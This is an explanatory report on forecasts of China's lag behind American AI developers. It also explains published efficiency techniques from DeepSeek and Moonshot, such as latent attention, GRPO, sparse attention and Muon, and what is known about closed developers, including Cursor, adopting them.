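The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecast that China would lag by three to six months through 2028. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and expected little change through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips, and the group tentatively estimated that sanctions made Chinese companies' compute 60% more expensive.

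The forecast depends on how much compute each country puts into one project. Google had about 15% of the world total, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026, and a single national project eventually has 10% of the world's compute. The leading American project has 15% to 20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much.

The predicted lag has been about right, since most estimates for 2026 are between four and eight months. But in late 2026 Chinese companies were still buying and renting chips separately and competing for scarce supply, rather than pooling them. Distillation and efficient methods probably kept them close instead.

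China's share of compute may also be lower than the forecast assumed. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports a Chinese research team's estimate that China will spend $220 billion on AI this year, about a quarter of the American total. Capital spending by major Chinese technology companies is about an eighth of that by their American counterparts. If compute still costs 60% more in China, Chinese spending would buy between a thirteenth and a sixth as much compute as American spending. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's compute and 16 times as much as China, which would put China's share below 5%. On that estimate, China would fall well short of the scenario's 10% even if it pooled all its compute.

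### Will a Chinese developer take the lead?

Forecasters on prediction sites did well on an early question with a low bar. Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) opened in January. Its 37 forecasters gave it an 81% probability, and it resolved as "yes" five weeks later. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 on the ECI until that May, so the question evidently didn't require matching the best American model.

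The State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* made a more demanding prediction, that a Chinese model would take first place on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena (which ranks models by users' votes) or the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and stay there through routine updates. By July 2026 Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, but none had taken and held first place. In late November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3% in October, a record low, though even a small percentage gap can mean a lag of months.

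Traders on the betting site Polymarket were more doubtful. In May 2026, the market *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* implied a 9% chance that a Chinese company would have the top text score on LMArena at any point before the end of the year. Only about $10,000 had been traded, so the price is weak evidence of what informed people thought.

Chinese researchers have disagreed about the longer term. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, a moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20% and called that very optimistic, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports his answer as less than 20%. Lin estimated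 that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute, and said that serving customers already used most of his team's compute.

Yao Shunyu of Tencent called the probability "quite high" because Chinese companies quickly reproduce whatever others discover and often improve on it. But he listed several conditions, including breakthroughs in chipmaking machines, better software for Chinese chips, more business customers willing to pay and more researchers willing to take risks. So his forecast depends partly on China solving the shortage that made Lin pessimistic.

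### When will Chinese models reach the 2026 frontier?

After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027. Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. The leading public model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was also released that June, so Musk was predicting a lag of about seven to nine months, no shorter than usual.

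Neither man named a test, so Tang could argue that he was right within weeks, when Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on one research group's benchmarks in July. But K3 scored 5 points lower than Fable 5 on the ECI. Tang had warned in January that the gap might be widening. That is compatible with his reply to Musk, because Chinese models can catch up with a June model by December and still fall further behind if American models have improved faster.

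A straight-line extrapolation of CAISI's test data suggests that a Chinese model will match GPT-5.5 around February 2027. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale in April 2026, compared with 1260 for GPT-5.5. Chinese models would have to gain about 46 points a month to close that gap in ten months. American models improved slightly faster, by about 54 points a month, between GPT-5, which performed about as well as V4 Pro, and GPT-5.5.

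GLM-5.2 was three months ahead of that line. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which would have scored about 1020 if American progress was steady, and the line doesn't reach 1020 until September. But the line can't reflect the November rule on rented chips or the newer safeguards against distillation. The next flagships from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which might reach GPT-5.5's level, may also come too late for February.

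Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two to three years, because of the controls and because China would struggle to expand chip production quickly. It thought the compute gap had probably been fairly steady but could soon widen, as American developers were about to get data centres with millions of chips each. It was less certain about later years, which would depend largely on Chinese chipmakers and on how hard Beijing pushed for more powerful AI. Measurements of the lag since then are too uncertain to show a lasting change.

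By late November, some observers expected the gap to grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that limits on rented chips and distillation could widen the lag from between three and six months to as many as nine. By the lag formula, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, going from six months behind to nine would be equivalent to Chinese developers losing about half their effective compute.

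Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicted in May that American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if Washington stopped smuggling, remote access and distillation. Otherwise, Chinese models would be only a few months behind.

| Forecast | Made | What would settle it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: 81% chance of a frontier Chinese model before 2027 | January 2024 | The site's ruling | Resolved "yes" in February 2024 |
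| Amodei: only the US and its allies will have AI smarter than almost all humans, unless China gets millions of chips | January 2025 | Who has such AI when it arrives, expected in 2026–27 | Open; the chip condition is ambiguous |
| AI Futures Project: a lag of 3 to 6 months | 2025 | Measured lags through 2028 | About right so far, but China hasn't pooled its chips |
| State of AI Report: a Chinese model takes the lead | 2025 | First place on a major leaderboard | Not met by July 2026 |
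| Lin: 20% chance of a Chinese leader | January 2026 | The leading company in 2029–31 | Open |
| Epoch AI: the gap is unlikely to narrow much | April 2026 | The lag in 2028–29 | Open; no lasting change yet |
| CAISI data extended in a straight line: a Chinese model matches GPT-5.5 | Data from April 2026 | A score of about 1260 by February 2027 | Open; ahead of the line in June |
| Polymarket: 9% chance of a Chinese lead | May 2026 | Top text score on LMArena by 31 December 2026 | Open for a few more weeks |
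| Anthropic: a lead of 12 to 24 months if the loopholes close | May 2026 | The lag in 2028, if enforcement is strict | Open; Washington has begun to tighten the rules |
| Musk: China matches the June frontier by early 2027; Tang: sooner | June 2026 | No agreed test | Depends on the benchmark |
| scaling01: a Chinese model matches Claude Mythos Preview | July 2026 | An equal ECI score by March 2027 | Open |
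| Tom's Hardware: the lag may reach nine months | November 2026 | Lags of models released in 2027 | Open |

A related Metaculus question about chips, *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024), is also due to close on 31 December. In October 2024, forecasters gave a 71% probability that a Chinese frontier model would be trained mainly on Chinese chips before 2027.

### Enforcement and pooling

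Much of the disagreement about 2028 stems from different assumptions about how well export controls will be enforced. The AI Futures Project assumed that enforcement would stay poor, and expected this to let a slight US lead in 2027 shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, it expected the United States to have a strong lead until 2035 or later.

The lag formula gives a rough check on Anthropic's forecast. Suppose Chinese models start six months behind, strict enforcement halves their developers' compute, and ending distillation cuts their effective compute by another factor of three. Together, these losses would leave them with a sixth of the effective compute they would otherwise have. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, this adds about 8 months to the lag, bringing it to 14. If it grows only sixfold, the same losses add 12 months, bringing the lag to 18. Both results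 are within Anthropic's range, but they assume that distillation stops completely. A lag of 24 months would require much larger losses or some other advantage for American developers.

Anthropic's forecast would be hard to prove wrong because enforcement is never perfect. If Chinese models were still close in 2028, the company could blame the remaining loopholes. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's writing on China to religious dogma, partly for the company's unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. A fair test would need to specify in advance how much smuggling, renting and distillation could remain for the loopholes to count as closed.

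Pooling compute could matter as much as enforcing export controls. By the same formula, a Chinese project with 1% of the world's compute would be 12 to 13 months behind an American one with 15% to 20%. With 10%, it would be two to three months behind, assuming Chinese companies could combine their scattered clusters and agree on who would run the project.

### Returns to compute and research talent

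Forecasters also disagree about how far talented researchers can make up for missing compute. The AI Futures Project argues that talent can't make up for much of it, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model, expanding the research workforce 1,000-fold with AI researchers as good as the best humans speeds up progress only 25-fold. It concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would barely matter.

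That conclusion may be too strong. If the model's result came from a simple power law, four times as much talent would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. But China may not have such an advantage. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

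### How soon very powerful AI arrives

The case for strict controls is strongest if very powerful AI is close, because delaying China by a few years would let American developers build it first. They could then use it to speed up their own research and move further ahead. If very powerful AI is decades away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls mainly reduce American chipmakers' sales.

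Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argued in February that AI progress had reached a plateau, so it no longer made sense to keep American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market. The AI Futures Project accepts part of this reasoning. It expects AI to accelerate AI research dramatically in 2027 or 2028, but agrees that China would be in a strong position if this happened in the 2030s instead.

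The frontier rose faster than usual on the ECI between October 2025 and April 2026, which counts against the claim of a plateau. This doesn't show that superintelligence is near, so the conditional argument for looser controls still stands. But a short lead can matter even without superintelligence. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first access to its hacking abilities.

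## Which published techniques can a closed developer use, and how do they work?

Several techniques that DeepSeek and Moonshot have published could be useful to closed developers. They reduce the memory or computation a model needs, or help it learn more from the same amount of training. Most build on earlier ideas from Google, other companies or universities, and the Chinese developers' main contribution was often to make an idea work in a very large model.

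### Compressing the record of earlier text

In each layer of a language model, a step called attention lets every token use information from the tokens before it. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of that earlier token's value it uses. Large models do this many times in parallel, in separate "heads" that can pick up different relationships between tokens.

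The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so a serving system stores them in a key–value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. The cache grows with each token, and the chip has to read it again to produce the next one. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that memory speed then limits the chip more than processing power does.

DeepSeek's answer was multi-head latent attention, which it introduced with DeepSeek-V2 in 2024 and used again in V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations, which amount to three steps:

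1. Multiply the token's internal representation, a list of 7,168 numbers, by a matrix that shrinks it to 512 numbers.
2. Store those 512 numbers, plus a 64-number key that carries the token's position and serves all the heads.
3. When a later token needs the keys and values, use other matrices to expand the 512 numbers into a separate key and value for each head.

The model learns these matrices during training, so it also learns which information to keep. The expansion takes extra calculation, but a chip that is waiting for data from memory has unused computing capacity.

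V3 has 128 heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers. For each token and layer, the two methods store:

- Standard attention: 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers.
- Latent attention: 512 + 64 = 576 numbers, or about a 57th as many.

V3 has 61 layers and uses two bytes for each number, so it stores about 70 kilobytes per token. A text of 131,072 tokens takes about 9 gigabytes. Standard attention would need 524 gigabytes for the same text, which is more than six H100s can hold.

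But few large models still used standard attention. Google researchers had published multi-query attention in 2019 and grouped-query attention in 2023, which save memory by letting several heads share the same keys and values. Zhao and colleagues compared V3 with two models that use the grouped version:

| Model | Memory per token | Compared with V3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 4.7 times |
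| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 7.3 times |

Part of this difference comes from the number of layers, since Llama has 126 and V3 has 61. In each layer, both other models store 2,048 numbers per token. A developer that already used grouped-query attention would therefore cut storage per layer by a factor of about 3.6, not 57, by switching to latent attention. DeepSeek reports that latent attention performs about as well as standard attention.

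A rival can rebuild latent attention from the published equations and check its version against V3's weights. The method changes the model's structure, so it is simplest to adopt at the start of a new pretraining run. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites two methods for fitting it into existing models, which may let a developer avoid starting a new run.

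### Many small experts

In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few small networks called experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), by Noam Shazeer, Geoffrey Hinton, Jeff Dean and other researchers, mostly at Google, had already applied this idea to language models.

DeepSeek used smaller experts and more of them. In most of V3's layers, the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one additional shared expert handles every token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

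Smaller experts give the router more combinations to choose from without adding computation. For example, a layer that has 64 experts and uses two for each token has 2,016 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and using eight of the resulting 256 takes the same amount of computation but allows about 410 trillion combinations.

The router can also send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Earlier designs added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bonus that affects only which experts the router selects. After every training step, the system lowers the bonus by 0.001 for overused experts and raises it by 0.001 for underused ones.

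Zhao and colleagues report that training takes 250 billion operations per token for V3, 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and 2,448 billion for Llama 405B. V3 therefore needed about a tenth of Llama's computation per token, and DeepSeek found it stronger than Llama on most tests. However, V3 came out five months later and the two models differ in their data and many other details, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The smaller Qwen model needed only about 1.6 times as much computation per token as V3.

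Splitting a model into experts reduces calculation but not memory, because the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters. It also adds traffic between chips, since each token must travel to the chips that hold its experts. On DeepSeek's H800s, this communication would have taken about as long as the calculation. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, to run the two at the same time. It also sent each token to no more than four servers and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. A rival can copy the layout of the experts from the paper, but it has to adapt the scheduling to its own chips and network.

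### Training with 8-bit numbers

DeepSeek also trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers rather than 16-bit ones, which were more usual. This halves the memory the numbers take up and, in theory, doubles the speed of the main calculations. But an 8-bit format covers a narrow range of sizes. Engineers normally scale a whole table of numbers so that the largest just fits, so one unusually large number can shrink the ordinary ones almost to zero.

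DeepSeek reduced this problem by separately scaling each group of 128 intermediate results and each 128-by-128 block of parameters. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding 8-bit products. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code therefore moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. It kept higher precision throughout for the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router.

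To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. Their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training. Other researchers had already trained models in 8 bits, but DeepSeek claimed to be the first to show that this works for an extremely large model. Rivals may need less custom code than DeepSeek did, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips can scale small groups of numbers in hardware.

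With all these methods together, V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours to train:

| Stage | H800-hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 |
| Extra training on longer texts | 119,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 |

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this comes to about $5.6 million. The total doesn't reveal how much each technique saved.

### Scoring answers against each other

Reinforcement learning has to measure whether an answer was better or worse than expected, since a correct answer to a hard question should count for more than a correct answer to an easy one. Proximal policy optimisation, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains a second model to predict each answer's score, or reward. This "value model" is usually about as large as the model developers want to improve, so it takes a lot of memory and computation.

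*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without the value model. The model answers the same question several times, and the method compares each answer's reward r with those of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose the model gives four answers, and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1:

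- Mean: (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5.
- Differences from the mean: 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5.
- Standard deviation: 0.5.
- Scores: +1, −1, −1 and +1.

Training then makes the tokens in the first and fourth answers more likely and those in the other two less likely. Two safeguards keep the changes small. One stops rewarding changes to a token's probability beyond a set limit in a single update, and the other penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

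Other groups of four show how the weights shift:

| Correct answers | Score of a correct answer | Score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

If every answer to a question is right or every answer is wrong, the standard deviation is zero. The version in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero, so every score is zero. The model learns nothing from such a question, so a developer needs questions that its model solves only some of the time.

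DeepSeek tested GRPO on a small language model built for mathematics, using about 144,000 questions and 64 answers to each. The model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. These gains measure the benefit of reinforcement learning as a whole, not how much compute GRPO saved over the older method.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the older method holds three sets of model weights in memory (the current model, the reference copy and the value model), and GRPO needs only the first two. But GRPO usually needs many more answers per question, and generating answers often uses most of the chips in reinforcement learning, so the total cost probably falls by less than a third.

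The idea of rewarding better-than-expected outcomes goes back at least to the computer scientist Ronald Williams in 1992. DeepSeek introduced the use of the group's own mean and spread when training language models. Other researchers have since revised the formula, partly because dividing by the spread can give rare successes a very large weight. For example, one correct answer among 64 would score +7.9. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates the original formula to two revisions, DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

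GRPO is probably the easiest of these techniques to copy, since its formula takes only a few lines of code. It is harder to assemble many questions whose answers a program can check, and to run the system that generates millions of attempts.

### Reading only part of a long text

Latent attention makes the stored record smaller, but the model still compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which limits the main attention step to the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. A small scoring network, the "lightning indexer", rates every earlier token against the current one, and the main attention step uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest ratings.

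For the last token of a 131,072-token text, the main attention step therefore does 131,072 / 2,048 = 64 times less work. Averaged over the whole text, it does about 32 times less, because early tokens have little preceding text to skip.

The indexer still has to rate every earlier token, so its work grows with the square of the length. *IndexCache* (2026) describes it as about an order of magnitude cheaper than the main attention step. If rating a token costs exactly a tenth as much as attending to it, the total at the end of the same text, as a share of the original attention work, is:

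- Rating all earlier tokens: 1/10 = 0.100.
- Attending to the chosen 2,048: 1/64 = 0.016.
- Total: 0.116, a saving of nearly 9-fold.

On this assumption, the saving can't exceed tenfold, however long the text is. Later designs reduce the computation needed for rating. In Z.ai's GLM-5.2, four layers share one indexer, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026). In the same example, this would cut the computation for rating to 0.025 and raise the total saving to about 25-fold.

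*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead merges groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries before the indexer rates them. Other layers in V4 compress the text much more heavily. In the smaller V4-Flash, 20 layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). In those layers, a million-token text becomes about 7,800 entries. All these savings are counts of operations within the attention step. The experts' work doesn't shrink, so the saving for the whole model is smaller.

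Selective reading predates DeepSeek's work. OpenAI published a sparse version of the Transformer in 2019, and Quest, an academic method from 2024, selected earlier text according to the current query. DeepSeek contributed a trainable selector that uses little compute and picks out individual tokens in a very large model.

A rival could add sparse attention to an existing model by training it further, as DeepSeek did with V3.1-Terminus, instead of pretraining a new one. DeepSeek first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer, which selects the tokens to attend to, to predict which tokens full attention would weight most heavily. Then it switched on the selection and trained the indexer and the rest of the model together. DeepSeek also released working code, but it assumes latent attention, so a rival with a different design would have to adapt it.

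### Replacing most of the record

Sparse attention still stores something for every earlier token. Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot published in late 2025, replaces this growing record with a fixed-size table. For each new token, a layer looks up the value the table holds for the token's key, subtracts it from the new value, and adds the difference to the table. If the table holds 3 for a key and the new value is 5, the layer adds 2 to get 5. A simpler method that only added values would end up with 8. Old entries also fade over time.

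A fixed table can't keep every detail of a long text, so developers combine these layers with ordinary attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), another developer's technical report, describes a model with three Kimi layers for each full-attention layer, so only a quarter of its layers keep a growing record.

The same report includes a test done outside Moonshot, which compared Moonshot's version with Gated DeltaNet, an earlier method from researchers at MIT and Nvidia that Alibaba used in Qwen3-Next. Gated DeltaNet makes everything in a head's table fade at the same rate, while Moonshot's version gives each row its own rate. In models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching to Moonshot's version lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. The test covers only Moonshot's refinement and used models far smaller than frontier ones,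 but it shows that another developer could rebuild the method and benefit from it.

### A faster way to learn: Muon

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW had been the standard optimiser for nearly a decade when Keller Jordan and six co-authors published Muon in a 2024 blog post. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts a whole matrix of parameters at once.

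A change to a matrix combines many separate patterns of change, each with its own strength. In practice a few strong patterns tend to dominate, so the model learns little from the weak ones. Muon averages the recent changes and then makes their strengths nearly equal. It does this by applying a formula to the matrix five times, which changes each strength x to:

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.70, 0.71 and 0.70 after five rounds, so a hundredfold difference almost disappears. Muon then rescales the whole change to a suitable size. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) traces the equalising method to mathematical work from the early 1970s.

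Moonshot adapted the Muon optimizer for large models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and adjusted the size of the updates to each parameter matrix. It then trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens and released the weights. Moonshot reported that Muon was twice as compute-efficient as AdamW.

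Other tests mostly found a gain from Muon, though not always a twofold one. In *Muon* (2025), a separate study of models with latent attention and experts, the optimizer needed 48% to 52% as many operations as AdamW to reach the same loss. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested two larger models, with 30 and 72 billion parameters, and found that Muon matched or beat AdamW. Muon's advantage grew when each training step used more data.

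In larger training runs, attention scores, which are the products of queries and keys, could grow out of control. The reading notes *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) describe Moonshot's solution, MuonClip, which checks the scores after each update and shrinks the matrices that produce the queries and keys if the largest score exceeds a limit. If the limit were 100 and the largest score 400, halving both matrices would bring that score back to 100. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot used MuonClip to pretrain a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any spikes in the loss.

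The K2 run is good evidence that Muon can be stable at large scale, but weaker evidence that it halves the compute needed for training, because there was no matching AdamW run for comparison. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter and token, K2's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 60 times as many as the largest runs in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. In a small test in *Musec* (2026), training broke down at the highest learning rate with MuonClip as well as Muon. The title of *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes another drawback.

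A rival needs good software to run Muon on many chips. Muon's originators estimated that it would add about 0.5% to the computation needed to train a model like Llama 405B. But *Dion* (2025) calculated that a simple version, in which many chips repeat the same work, would add 24 seconds to each of about a million steps, or 278 days in total. Engineers can instead divide the work among the chips, which requires more communication between them. One advantage of Muon is that it stores one running average per parameter, while AdamW stores two, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026).

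### What publication leaves out

Papers on open models usually reveal much more about the architecture than about the training data. The V3 report gives the number of layers, the learning rates and the batch sizes, but covers the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data in a few general sentences. It mentions a higher share of mathematics and programming than in V2, more languages, and less repetition, but not the sources or the exact mixture. Released weights don't fill this gap, because nobody can recover the full training texts from them.

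Most failed experiments also stay private. The V3 report describes one, in which training became unstable when DeepSeek scaled intermediate results in square blocks. But the report's total of 2.788 million chip-hours explicitly excludes earlier research and tests of the architecture, methods and data. Epoch AI estimated that final training took about 12% of MiniMax's research compute. If DeepSeek's share was the same, its unpublished work took roughly 20 million chip-hours. A rival that knows only the successful design can skip much of that work, but it doesn't know which of its own variations DeepSeek has already tried and rejected.

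The engineering is only partly public. DeepSeek trained V3 with HAI-LLM, a software framework it wrote from scratch, and used low-level instructions to tune communication to its own network. When serving the model, it makes extra copies of the busiest experts and reviews which ones to copy about every ten minutes. DeepSeek later released code for several components, including DualPipe, but not the whole framework. Code for Nvidia's chips is also of limited use to a developer such as Google, which trains on chips it designs itself and would have to write its own version.

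A closed developer already has its own data and training software, so these omissions matter less to it than to a newcomer. It still has to test each method in its own models, because a setting that works with DeepSeek's architecture and data may not work with others. For example, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* describes using the Muon optimiser to train a model that combined attention with Mamba, a different way of processing text. Some of the Mamba parameters learned better with AdamW, so the researchers used both optimisers in the same model.

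## Have closed developers adopted techniques from open models?

Some closed developers have adopted techniques from open models. Microsoft has published a list of design choices that includes Chinese methods and code, and the coding company Cursor built two of its models on Moonshot's weights. There is much less evidence for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None of them appears to have said publicly that one of its closed models uses a method from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

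Closed developers rarely say how they build their models, so their silence about techniques from open models is weak evidence that they haven't adopted any. GPT-5 or Claude could use latent attention, DeepSeek's method of compressing what a model stores about earlier text, without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

### What counts as evidence

The table ranks the available kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

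| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's account of a finished model | Which methods that model uses | Closed developers rarely publish one, and they choose what to include |
| A product that turns out to run on open weights | That the product inherited the open model's design | The company's other models may not share it |
| An open release by a closed developer | The architecture, which anyone can inspect | The company may build its private models differently |
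| Timing, price or speed | That uptake is possible | Newer chips, a smaller model or thinner profits could explain the same change |

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Mark Zuckerberg said that DeepSeek had "advances that we will hope to implement in our systems", according to Fortune (2025). Meta clearly wanted to use some of DeepSeek's work, but a remark about plans is weaker evidence of adoption than an account of a finished model. The remark doesn't identify the advances, and Meta may have tested them and found no benefit.

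Many broader claims about adoption have less evidence to support them. For example, fafi25's *The Foundation Nobody Owns* describes GRPO, DeepSeek's method for scoring a model's answers against each other, as a default well beyond open models, but names no closed developer that uses it.

### How methods travel

The simplest way for closed developers to adopt a technique from an open model is to read the paper describing it. Epoch AI points out that developers with plenty of compute can copy those with little, especially those that release their models, and that big AI companies still follow the academic literature. Reading a paper leaves no public trace, so outsiders can't measure how often this happens.

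Nvidia has added the Muon optimiser to Megatron, its software for training large models. In Nvidia's test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 with 256 chips, training ran only slightly slower with Muon than with the older AdamW. A rival that already uses Megatron can now try Muon without writing its own version or reading Moonshot's papers.

Weights carry a whole design at once, and a company that trains an open model further keeps that design unless it deliberately changes it.

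Researchers who change employers can bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Keller Jordan, who led the work on Muon, is now at OpenAI, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). OpenAI could therefore use Muon without relying on anything Moonshot published. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have said that it trains with Muon, and hiring Jordan doesn't prove that it does.

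The same article describes Polar Express, a refinement of Muon that recalculates the coefficients in its equalising formula at every round. Noah Amsel, one of its creators, says that Microsoft Research uses it and that it has also been used for "frontier-scale" models. He doesn't name those models, and they could be open.

Data on where Chinese researchers work don't show that anyone brought methods from Chinese AI companies to the United States, though they are often used to support the idea that knowledge flows there. Chinese AI talent made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, according to Qian, and most of the Chinese-origin researchers who worked there in 2019 have stayed. This suggests that American institutions keep their Chinese staff, but the researchers who stayed were already in the United States four years before Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek.

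A better test would be to count the people who left DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba for American developers. There may not be many. DeepSeek had only about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, so few people know its methods firsthand. Some researchers also move from the United States to China. Qian mentions Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, as prominent returnees.

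### Cursor and the Kimi weights

Companies that build products on open weights leave much clearer evidence. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. After users spotted references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

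According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing possible base models on coding knowledge, how well they predicted the code in Cursor's own software, how well they kept track of changing information, and how efficiently they would run. Cursor then trained the model further on code and used reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, which would mean that Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the base had.

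| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's setup | SWE-bench Multilingual, developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | Not given |

CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's engineers, so it suits Composer 2, which Cursor trained for that kind of work. On the public benchmark, Composer 2 scored only slightly higher than the base model did in Moonshot's reported results.

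Cursor adopted techniques from open developers as well as weights. Composer 2 inherited latent attention from Kimi. Cursor used it to reduce communication during training by sending the compressed records between chips and expanding them on arrival. It also used DeepEP, code that DeepSeek released for moving tokens between chips that hold different experts. To make the model faster, Cursor added layers that predict several tokens ahead, a technique DeepSeek had used in V3 and Meta researchers had proposed earlier.

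For reinforcement learning, Cursor followed Dr. GRPO, a revision of DeepSeek's GRPO method. Cursor left out GRPO's division by the spread of rewards within a group, which magnifies trivial differences between equally correct answers, and its correction for answer length, which introduces a bias. Cursor therefore benefited from both DeepSeek's method and published criticism of it.

Cursor was more open about the next version, stating in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that the model starts from the same Kimi weights. It had trained Composer 2 with AdamW but switched to Muon for Composer 2.5's continued pretraining. Cursor split Muon's work across its chips so that each update took 0.2 seconds on the trillion-parameter model.

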